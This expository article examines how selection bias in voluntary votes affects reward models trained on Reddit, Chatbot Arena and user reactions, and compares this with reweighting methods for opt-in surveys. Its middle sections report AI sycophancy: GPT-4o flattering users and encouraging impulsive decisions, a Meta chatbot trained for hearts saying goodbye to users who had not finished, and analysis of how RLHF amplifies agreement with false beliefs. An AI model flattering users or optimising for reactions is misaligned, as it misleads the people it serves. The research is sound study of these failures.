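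Stanford's timing rule, which keeps only pairs won by the later comment, removes some of the effect of exposure but not herding. It can make stray early upvotes more common in the data. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the earlier one averages 15 upvotes because more people see it. The later one averages 10, or 12.5 if it gets a stray upvote at the start. The later reply will win about 14 percent of the time without the stray upvote and 28 percent with it. If half the later replies get such a vote, they will be the winners in two thirds of the pairs the rule keeps.

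Exposure also depends on more than time. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, a 2024 study of mental health discussions on Reddit, compared real upvotes with a simulation in which votes arrived evenly over time and were assigned at random to the comments available. The first 30 percent of comments got more upvotes than in the simulation. Their position or visible scores may have helped them, but they may also have been better comments.

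### What the experiments leave out

These experiments estimate how a score or position affects later votes, but they don't measure the opinions of people who never vote. On the news site, even the comments that received no false votes were scored only by people who chose to vote. Subtracting the effect of the false votes would recover those voters' behaviour but would still leave out the judgment of the rest of the audience.

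The experiments with paid participants avoid this problem only by changing the task. Lerman and Hogg prompted people to recommend more stories if they tried to finish too early, and Burghardt and colleagues required a choice for every question. Their results show how people choose when they have to respond, but not who would have responded without pay.

Simulated readers don't yet solve this problem either. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), twelve readers played by a language model all upvoted a comment whatever its starting score, so the simulation showed no herding. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), AI agents chose papers with a random head start 60 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same papers without one. The tasks differed, but results this far apart give little reason to use AI agents to estimate how people would vote.

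A website could measure herding and position effects directly by hiding scores and shuffling replies for a random group of readers, though it would still have to survey nonvoters.

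## What models trained on votes turn out to prefer

To find out whether a reward model's preferences extend beyond the voters, researchers must compare the model with people who did not cast the votes, since tests on more votes from the same site cannot show this. Rosset and colleagues made this comparison with paid annotators, and a few other teams have made similar ones.

### Stories from Reddit

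*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to judge fiction. The data come from the subreddit WritingPrompts, where people post short stories in response to a prompt and others vote on them. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the gap had to be at least a quarter of the winner's total. As in Stanford's dataset, the winner also had to have been posted later.

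The longer story won 65 percent of these pairs. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. To see whether balancing mattered, they also trained a small model on 1.03 million unbalanced pairs. It strongly preferred longer stories and levelled off at 70 percent accuracy on the balanced test. A test on unbalanced pairs would have made this preference look like an ability to judge quality.

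The best reward models agreed with the voters on 78 percent of the test pairs. The best off-the-shelf AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73 percent, and small open models on 56 to 60 percent. The reward models had been trained on tens of thousands of earlier votes from the same forum, WritingPrompts, so their five-point lead may come more from learning the forum's tastes than from judging fiction better. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, they found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, so readers of a literary magazine might choose differently.

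Fein and colleagues then tested whether people outside the forum shared the reward model's preferences. They had two AI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. They showed these pairs to 46 crowd workers in the US and UK, and 10 to 13 workers judged each pair. The workers chose the story the model had picked as best 57 percent of the time and the other story 41 percent of the time. Claude's choices did no better than chance.

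Workers comparing the best and worst of 64 stories sided with the reward model in about 58 percent of the judgments that favoured either story. This is evidence that the forum's votes reflect something other readers value too, but the agreement is weak, since two such stories should be easy to tell apart.

The unusual make-up of Reddit's voters may not explain the whole drop from 78 to 58 percent, because the stories changed along with the readers. Stories that an AI model writes for the same prompt may be more alike than stories by different people, which would make choices between them less reliable. Asking the crowd workers to judge the original Reddit pairs would separate the two explanations, since only the readers would differ.

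### Naming the community

WritingPrompts is a single forum, but most vote datasets pool many. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) studied the differences between forums that pooling hides. They collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on five themes, using Stanford's timing rule and keeping only pairs in which one reply scored at least twice as high as the other. They trained one reward model on the questions and replies alone, and another that also received the subreddit's name.

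The researchers also used the pairs to train models to write answers, again with and without the subreddit's name. They then used GPT-4 to judge which of two answers would get more upvotes in that subreddit. In another test, they gave the model the name of a randomly chosen subreddit instead of the right one.

| Theme | Reward model accuracy without the name | Reward model accuracy with the name | Answers written with the name beat answers without it | Answers for a random subreddit beat answers for the right one |
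|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The subreddit's name improved the reward model's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The communities may mostly agree about what makes a good reply, or the question may usually reveal which community it came from. Kumar and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in the written answers, where the name helped less when a separate model could already guess the subreddit from the question.

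The written answers changed more, especially in history and politics, and the wrong name made them worse in every theme. But GPT-4 judged the answers, not members of these communities, and it may have favored answers that fit a stereotype of those members.

The researchers therefore also recruited human annotators for eight subreddits. They favoured the answers written with the name in 46.5 percent of comparisons and the other answers in 37.1 percent, with the rest ties. The gap was widest for the Conservative subreddit, at 50.6 to 27.6 percent, and results for the history forums were mixed.

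The annotators were also predicting upvotes instead of giving their own preferences. About 42 percent of them were new to the subreddit they judged and had prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with communities, because 18.8 percent of the answers from the model without subreddit names were marked as gibberish by at least one annotator, compared with 14.2 percent from the model with them.

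Even so, the results suggest that a pooled dataset can blend conflicting preferences. Suppose it contains 300 pairs from a forum for experienced cyclists, where short replies win 80 percent of the time, and 100 pairs from a beginners' forum, where long replies win 80 percent of the time. Short replies win 260 of the 400 pairs, or 65 percent, so a reward model that cannot distinguish the forums will favour short replies for everyone. The experienced cyclists' preference prevails because their forum supplied more pairs, whether or not it has more readers.

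Naming the community would fix this example, but it would not correct the selection within each forum. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each community as if its members agreed, because Reddit does not release individual votes. A model that answers for the subreddit Conservative has learned from the people who vote there. Readers who don't vote and conservatives who never visit may have different preferences.

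### An audit of reward models' opinions

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how closely seven publicly available reward models match the opinions of different groups. One test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Elle recorded the reward each model gave to each possible answer, then used the softmax formula to turn the rewards for each question into shares. The share for an answer with reward $r$ is $e^r$ divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the answers. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry probability.

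Elle compared these shares with the answers of real respondents. The agreement score is 1 if the two sets of shares are identical and 0 if they are as far apart as possible. For example, if a group splits 60 to 40 between two answers and the rewards imply 80 to 20, the score is 0.8. When the answers have an order, such as from "very good" to "very bad", a mismatch between neighboring answers lowers the score less than one between distant answers.

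A second test used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models that includes participants' ratings and background information. Agreement with all PRISM respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models, and agreement varied more between models than between groups.

These scores depend partly on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a model gives three answers rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the top answer's share is 67 percent. Doubling the rewards keeps the order the same but raises that share to 87 percent. A low score can therefore mean that a model ranks the answers correctly but exaggerates the differences between them.

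On the Pew questions, the seven models tended to be close to and far from the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and much lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.3). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

The audit can't show whether votes caused any of these opinions. Elle compared seven finished models without separating them by the source of their training labels, so the results don't establish whether any of them learned from forum votes. Opinions can also come from pretraining text, paid annotators, or the way the test presents the questions.

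The results don't appear to match Reddit's audience, in which college graduates are heavily overrepresented. To isolate the effect of votes, someone would have to train the same base model twice, once on votes and once on paid comparisons of the same answers, and then run Elle's test on both.

Elle also described a demographic group in the prompt, but this usually did not bring the models closer to that group. Kumar and colleagues supplied the community's name during training as well as in the prompt, which may be why this had more effect in their experiment.

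### The case for volunteer votes

Some researchers consider volunteer votes better than the alternatives. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model with rewards learned from people's judgments. The benchmark includes 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one.

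The researchers write that combining many such votes "provides an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference". They avoided expert annotators and AI judges because these might introduce their own biases, and they wanted prompts that people had written for their own purposes.

This argument is strong as far as measurement goes. An Arena voter compares two answers directly, while a Reddit voter reacts to one. Arena also gives both answers the same exposure and shows no score for voters to follow.

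Frick and colleagues also tested whether the votes were useful. They used each of nine reward models to train a copy of the same small language model, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 new votes. Reward models that had predicted the earlier votes more accurately tended to produce copies that won more of the new ones, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome. RewardBench, an older benchmark whose labels researchers had checked by hand, correlated negatively with the outcome for these top models. Earlier Arena votes are therefore a better guide than RewardBench for a developer who wants to please Arena visitors.

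But both sets of votes came from the same site, so the correlation would be just as high if its voters had unusual preferences.

Pooling many votes averages out individual quirks but not selection bias. The estimate is unbiased only if the data defect correlation is zero, meaning that whether people visit the site and vote there is unrelated to which answers they prefer. Neither the number of voters nor their variety is evidence of this. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, but English accounts for 55 percent of the votes, and Chinese and Russian for 11 percent each. This mix reflects who uses the site, not a population that the researchers defined.

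A researcher could test the claim by showing the same pairs of answers to a random sample of a target population. If the sample's choices split in the same way as the Arena votes, the claim holds for that population and those prompts. The prompts need a separate test because Arena visitors write those too. People in the random sample would have to write their own prompts and judge the answers.

Frick and colleagues also found a hint that voters partly reward presentation. When they adjusted the Arena results for style, the human votes in their benchmark predicted the adjusted results slightly less well, while the benchmark's tests of factual and mathematical correctness predicted them as well as before.

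### Whether the answers are preferences at all

All these comparisons assume that people have a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that they often don't. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

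Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20 percent of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

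The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so the errors did not cancel out. Excluding the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of the requests. The researchers leave open whether excluding them would produce a better reward model. Inattention may explain some of the inconsistency, although people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

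These annotators were recruited and had to give a rating, so the percentages don't apply to votes. Voluntary voting may have an advantage here, because a reader with no opinion doesn't have to vote. LaunchCast users, for example, were least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about. If people who don't vote are usually indifferent, counting only the votes does less harm.

People sometimes vote without much thought, as Reddit users do when they vote on posts they haven't opened. On Chatbot Arena, visitors learn which models they were comparing only after they vote, so some may vote just to find out.

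Non-attitudes also complicate the idea of nonresponse bias. If many silent readers have no settled preference between two replies, their survey answers would depend partly on how the researcher asked, and there would be no single true figure to compare the votes with. Asking some of these readers twice, with different wording, would show how serious this problem is.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

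AI companies also collect voluntary reactions from their own users, who at least belong to the population the product serves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model showed sycophancy, a tendency to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

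OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

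OpenAI's account does not compare people who clicked with people who didn't, so it contains no evidence of selection bias. A few enthusiastic clickers may still have made the model worse for everyone else.

The company's tests before the release point more towards short-term approval as the cause. It gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. Usage data includes people who never rate an answer, and overall the tests suggested that users liked the new model. If short-term approval was the cause, collecting a reaction from every user would not have solved the problem, because people can sincerely approve of flattery when they read it and be worse off for it later.

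The thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes were also not the only cause. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the votes alone, so nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

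### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment is more informative because the researchers changed the weight on user reactions and kept the other weights the same. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they combined their reward model for "Love" reactions, which appear as hearts, with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot:

| Weight on the love reward | Change in love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
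|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users got one of the three versions at random, so the training caused the increase. But hearts remained rare, rising 28 percent from about 100 per 100,000 replies to about 128. The score from the helpfulness reward fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the one with the highest weight.

Selection affected which replies got hearts. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation on a friendly note. A user may be just as pleased with a correct answer about a tax form but not give it a heart. After training, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful.

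Goodbyes show how selection bias can mislead a reward model. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users may be more likely to react to a goodbye without liking it any better than an ordinary reply. A reward model trained on the hearts will still score goodbyes higher, and a chatbot trained with that reward will say goodbye more often.

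The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The problem comes from when people react, so it could arise even if the users who gave hearts were perfectly representative of all users.

Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with users coming back. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a user gave hearts to on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. Ten points is a very large increase, since the average share is 0.1 percent. People who like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so the association doesn't show that training for hearts makes users stay.

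### How training enlarges a small tilt

A slight preference in the labels can become a strong habit in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They start with a base model, which gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt a probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$. Training raises the probability of high-reward answers but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result is

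$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty for moving away is weaker.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects the user 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that people who compare the two kinds of answer choose agreement 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.2. If all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$:

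| Optimisation pressure ($\beta$) | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

The labels were split 55 to 45 throughout, so the increase comes entirely from the pressure.

A similar thing happens when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, the best of four answers will agree unless all four are corrections. If each answer has a 70 percent chance of being a correction, all four will be corrections 24 percent of the time (0.7 to the fourth power), so the selected answer will agree 76 percent of the time. The size of the reward advantage doesn't matter, because selection depends only on which answer scores highest.

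In practice, rewards vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimisation pressure, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong pressure, the highest rewards matter more, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

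Meta's results move in the direction this theory predicts, but by less than its simplest form implies. If the weight on the love reward is the optimisation pressure and goodbyes have a constant reward advantage, a rise in goodbyes from 0.72 to 2.0 percent at a weight of 0.1 implies about 14 percent at a weight of 0.3, but the actual figure was 2.8 percent. The helpfulness and safety rewards probably limited the increase.

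Labels that don't come from forum votes often have small biases too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models trained on a widely used collection of several preference datasets. In a sample of this collection, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was labelled as better 54.4 percent of the time. On test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. A vote-trained model's preference for jargon may therefore be one it would also have learned from other labels.

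The formula applies whatever caused the imbalance in votes. The 55 percent could come from voters who differ from other readers, a temporary liking for flattery, or early upvotes that attracted later ones. It could also be the real preference of the whole target population, and training would amplify that in the same way.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. This is possible because a developer can check whether the user's belief is false. A learned preference for short replies about seized pedals is harder to correct, because whether it is an error depends on what the people who didn't vote would have preferred.

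## Tests of opt-in surveys against known answers

Nobody knows what a forum's readers who don't vote would have preferred, so it is hard to tell whether a correction to the votes has worked. Survey researchers can sometimes compare a survey with the true figure, such as an election result or a health agency's count of vaccine doses, and see how much a correction helped.

In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* got over two million replies to a mail-in poll on the presidential election. The replies pointed to a landslide for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. As Wang, Rothschild and colleagues recount in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), the magazine had polled mostly car owners, telephone owners and its own subscribers, groups that included too few of Roosevelt's core supporters.

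Pollsters then switched to random samples, but fewer and fewer of the people sampled respond. By one measure, the response rate for polls that dial random telephone numbers fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 9 percent in 2012. Polls with random samples therefore need correction too, by much the same methods as opt-in polls.

### How reweighting works

Poststratification divides people into groups, takes the average answer in each group and combines these averages according to each group's share of the target population. If the population has $N_j$ people in group $j$, and the average answer among that group's respondents is $\hat{y}_j$, the corrected estimate is

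$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\, \hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Suppose 80 men and 20 women vote on a reply, while the target population is half men and half women. Among these voters, 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women approve. That is 48 men and 8 women, so the uncorrected approval rate is 56 percent. Giving each sex half the weight lowers it to 50 percent.

This amounts to counting each woman as 2.5 people and each man as 0.625. The estimate becomes less precise, because 20 women now supply half of it. Its random error is about the same as that of a sample of 64 people with equal weights. Survey researchers call the ratio of 100 to 64, about 1.6, the design effect.

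The correction is reliable only if the women who vote have similar opinions to the women who don't. Suppose the male voters are typical of men, but only 25 percent of all women approve, compared with 40 percent of those who vote. True approval is then 42.5 percent, so the corrected estimate of 50 is still 7.5 points too high. Reweighting can also make the error worse. If 70 percent of all women approve instead, true approval is 65 percent, and the correction moves the estimate from 9 points too low to 15.

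To poststratify on several traits at once, a researcher must know the population share of every combination, such as women under 30 with a college degree. Raking needs only the total for each trait. Suppose the 100 voters are 50 younger men, 30 older men, 10 younger women and 10 older women, and 40 percent of the target population is in the younger group. The researcher first scales men and women to 50 percent each, which leaves younger people at 56 percent. Scaling the age groups to 40 and 60 percent then lowers men to 48 percent. Adjusting by sex again returns men to 50 percent and leaves younger people at 40.3 percent. The researcher repeats these steps until both totals match the population. The combinations can still be wrong, because younger women now make up 17 percent of the weighted sample whatever their real share.

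Dividing people into smaller groups makes it more plausible that respondents resemble nonrespondents in the same group, but it leaves many groups with few respondents or none. Multilevel regression with poststratification deals with this by starting with a model that estimates each group's average answer from its own respondents and from similar groups. The fewer respondents a group has, the more its estimate depends on the similar groups.

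As a simplified example, suppose the model predicts 45 percent approval from similar groups and gives this prediction as much weight as eight respondents. If a group has two respondents and both approve, the estimate is (2 + 3.6)/10, or 56 percent, instead of 100. If a group has 200 respondents and 120 approve, the estimate is 59 percent, close to the group's own 60. The second step, ordinary poststratification, weights these estimates by the groups' shares of the population. The model fills gaps with information from similar respondents, so it can't correct for an opinion that makes people in every group less likely to respond.

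### Three surveys and one official count

The 2021 US vaccination campaign provided an unusually good test because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of adults who had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys that aimed to represent American adults.

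| Survey | Responses | Where the respondents came from | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per wave | Households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | A standing panel recruited by mail from postal addresses | 4.2 points |

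By the end of May, the Facebook survey's estimate of the vaccination rate was 70 percent and the CDC's figure was 53 percent, according to the Harvard Gazette in *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The small survey's margin of error included the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves. The two large surveys' margins almost never included it, because they were narrow and centered on inaccurate estimates.

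Bradley and colleagues used Meng's identity to calculate that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The Household Pulse had also lost over 99 percent of its effective sample size by May.

Inviting people at random doesn't prevent coverage or nonresponse bias. Both large surveys sent invitations to randomly selected people, so strictly speaking neither was opt-in. But the organisers of one could invite only Facebook users, and the organisers of the other could invite only households with known contact details, about 81 percent of those on the Census Bureau's address list. Many of those invited didn't respond.

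Both surveys had already weighted their results. The Facebook weights used age, gender, state and some other attributes of Facebook users, but not education or race. People without a college degree were therefore still underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points after weighting. The surveys found lower vaccination rates among these people, so their underrepresentation probably explains part of the error.

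A failure to weight on education and race can't explain all of the error, because the Household Pulse weighted on both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Vaccination also varied with political partisanship, which neither large survey recorded, and between rural and urban areas, but neither survey weighted on geography below the state level.

Bradley and colleagues tested how much the choice of weights mattered by reweighting one Axios–Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook weights. The error rose by 1 point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey's error at the time was 11 points. Most of the difference must therefore come from who answered or how they understood the question.

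Axios–Ipsos also gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither. This group made up 21 people in that wave, or 1 percent of the sample, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. Weighting could not have represented these people if the survey had included none of them.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure.

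### The reply from the survey's designers

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped design and run the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of this analysis. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but object to using the data defect correlation as a general measure of its quality.

Reinhart and Tibshirani object that the correlation mixes selection with other errors. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they calculate it from the total difference between a survey's result and the truth, and wrong answers contribute to that difference. Reinhart and Tibshirani give the example of a random sample in which everyone responds, but an intimidating interviewer leads them all to say they are vaccinated. If half the population is vaccinated, the calculated correlation is large even though there is no selection bias.

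In another example, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and say they are unvaccinated. The survey's estimate is 50 percent, which happens to be the true rate, so the calculated correlation is close to zero despite extreme selection. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that their calculation also captures measurement errors.

These errors could matter here because the surveys asked different questions. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as an answer. Some unvaccinated people may have found it easier to answer truthfully when they could say that a relative was vaccinated. Reinhart and Tibshirani present this only as a possibility because nobody had tested both wordings on the same population.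 If this happened, some of the 17 points is not selection bias, and better weights would not have removed it.

They also show that the error can grow while people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their model, the population is split into two equally large groups. People in one group are twice as likely to be vaccinated and four times as likely to respond, so they make up 80 percent of respondents. Early in the campaign, the vaccination rates might be 20 and 10 percent. The true average is then 15 percent and the survey's estimate is 18 percent, an error of 3 points. When the rates later reach 80 and 40 percent, the true average is 60 percent and the estimate is 72 percent, an error of 12 points.

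In this model, the survey also exaggerates the increase. Its estimate rises by 54 points while the true rate rises by 45, so their defence of the survey as a way to track trends holds only for the direction of change. Bradley and colleagues found the same kind of exaggeration in the real data.

The two teams also drew different conclusions from the ranking of states. They used the Kendall correlation, the share of pairs of states in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the published analysis, the Facebook survey's correlation with the official ranking rose from 0.31 in late March to 0.78 in May. Ignoring ties, about 66 percent of pairs were in the right order in March and 89 percent in May, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

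Reinhart and Tibshirani argue that ranking the states in March was hard. The states' true vaccination rates were all between about 20 and 40 percent, so many of the differences were tiny. In a simulation, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's March ranking, far more than the effective sample size for the national rate would suggest. The March ranking still wasn't good, but the simulation shows that a survey can be fairly informative about how states rank even when it is almost useless for estimating the national rate.

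### Levels and comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested this idea further with the global version of the Facebook survey, beginning with India. About 25,000 Indians answered each week in mid-2021, and on average the survey overestimated first-dose vaccination by 37 percentage points. A random-sample telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week was off by 14 points.

Even after weighting, the Facebook respondents differed from the Indian adult population in gender and education. Men made up 84 percent of the sample before weighting and 66 percent after, compared with 52 percent of adults. The weights used the gender in people's Facebook profiles, which often differed from the gender they reported in the survey. The weights didn't account for education, and about 74 percent of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13 percent of adults.

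The telephone sample matched the population closely on age, gender, education and rural residence, yet its error was 14 points. Its respondents may have differed from other Indians in ways these four traits don't capture, or some may have given inaccurate answers.

Comparisons were much more accurate. The researchers looked at the change in vaccination from week to week in both countries, and at the gap between women and men in the United States:

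| Estimate from the Facebook survey | Median error | Median effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| US vaccination rate | 12.8 points | 15 |
| Weekly change in the US rate | 0.7 points | 10,113 |
| Indian vaccination rate | 39 points | 2 |
| Weekly change in the Indian rate | −0.3 points | 1,922 |

These errors are small partly because weekly changes are small. The official US rate rose by roughly 3.5 points a week in the period studied, so an error of 0.7 points is about a fifth of the change. The effective sample sizes, which improved greatly, are a fairer measure because a random sample would also struggle to detect such small changes.

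The survey's estimate of the gap in vaccination rates between American women and men had an effective sample size of about 2,000, compared with 7 for its estimate of the overall rate. Both the survey and the official data showed that women were more likely to be vaccinated, but the median gap was 5 percentage points in the survey and 7 in the official data. A researcher using the survey would correctly conclude which group was ahead but would underestimate the gap by more than a quarter.

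Preference labels are comparisons too, so these results are more encouraging for vote data than the errors in the overall rates. But the Facebook survey asked much the same kinds of people the same question each week, so most of the error cancelled out when one week was compared with the next. Two replies on a forum can attract different voters, so comparing them is more like comparing two states, each with its own respondents and bias. The survey ranked the states poorly when their vaccination rates were close together.

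Repeated polls can show false changes in opinion if the mix of respondents shifts. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) concluded that most of the apparent swings in voters' support during the 2012 US presidential campaign came from changes in who responded. If a candidate's supporters become less willing to answer polls after a bad week, the candidate's support appears to fall even if nobody has changed sides.

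### The Xbox forecasts

One of the best examples of successfully correcting for selection bias also comes from the 2012 election. For the last 45 days of the campaign, people could answer a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform. The first time they took part, they also gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. In all, 345,858 people completed 750,148 interviews.

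Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of the electorate, and 65 percent of respondents were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19 percent of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

Wang and colleagues corrected the answers using multilevel regression with poststratification. Combining all eight traits gave 176,256 groups with about two respondents each on average, too few for simple averages to be useful in most groups. For each group, one model estimated the probability that a person supported either major candidate, and another estimated the probability that such a supporter favored Obama. The researchers then weighted the groups by their shares of the electorate, taken from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

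On the day before the election, the corrected estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the median error was 1.8 points. The corrected estimate was also close to the 2012 exit poll for women aged 65 and over, who must have been scarce among Xbox users. It put their support for Obama at 49.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in the exit poll.

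The researchers used exit polls from 2008 instead of 2012 so that a forecaster could have made the same calculation before the election. But the paper appeared afterwards, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand, and it covers only one election.

The political questions probably mattered a lot, because among people with similar political views and voting histories, owning an Xbox may have had little to do with how they voted. For example, a young male Xbox player who is a conservative Republican and voted for John McCain in 2008 is likely to vote much like other people with that history, even if he is unusual in many other ways. Correcting by age and sex alone would have meant assuming that young male Xbox players voted like all other young men.

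### A matched sample in 2024

The 60,000-person survey from the 2024 US presidential election still included too few Trump supporters after the organisers matched respondents to the adult population. Chooi left out the organisers' final weights, which were partly based on the election result and would have corrected the error automatically.

The typical error in the states was 13 points for Trump's share but only 5 points for Kamala Harris's. Part of the gap comes from including people who were undecided or didn't plan to vote, rather than from selection bias. But when Chooi kept only respondents who had voted or expected to, the error for Trump was still 11 points. Even counting all 2,999 unsure respondents as Trump supporters left the estimate of his support too low.

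States with larger samples had larger errors relative to their margins of error. For Trump, the errors in California and Texas were more than ten times the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate should vary by chance, while those in Vermont and Wyoming were within the usual range. Larger samples gave the large states narrower margins of error, so their estimates were not necessarily further off in percentage points.

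Chooi calculates that the national survey would have needed about 130,000 respondents of the same kind in Pennsylvania, more than twice its entire sample, to match the accuracy of a random sample of 1,000 people there.

Chooi also cites a 2016 *New York Times* exercise in which four pollsters made reasonable choices about weighting the same raw data and got four different results. The usual margin of error does not include this uncertainty either.

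### Where correction worked

Elections may be an unusually favourable test of opt-in surveys. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a 2013 task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which found that samples without random selection had often done well in election polling but that the evidence was less clear in other fields. Pollsters can ask about party and past votes, which are closely related to how people will vote, and earlier election results show how common each kind of voter is. The Household Pulse had data on education and race but no comparable political information, and its correction failed.

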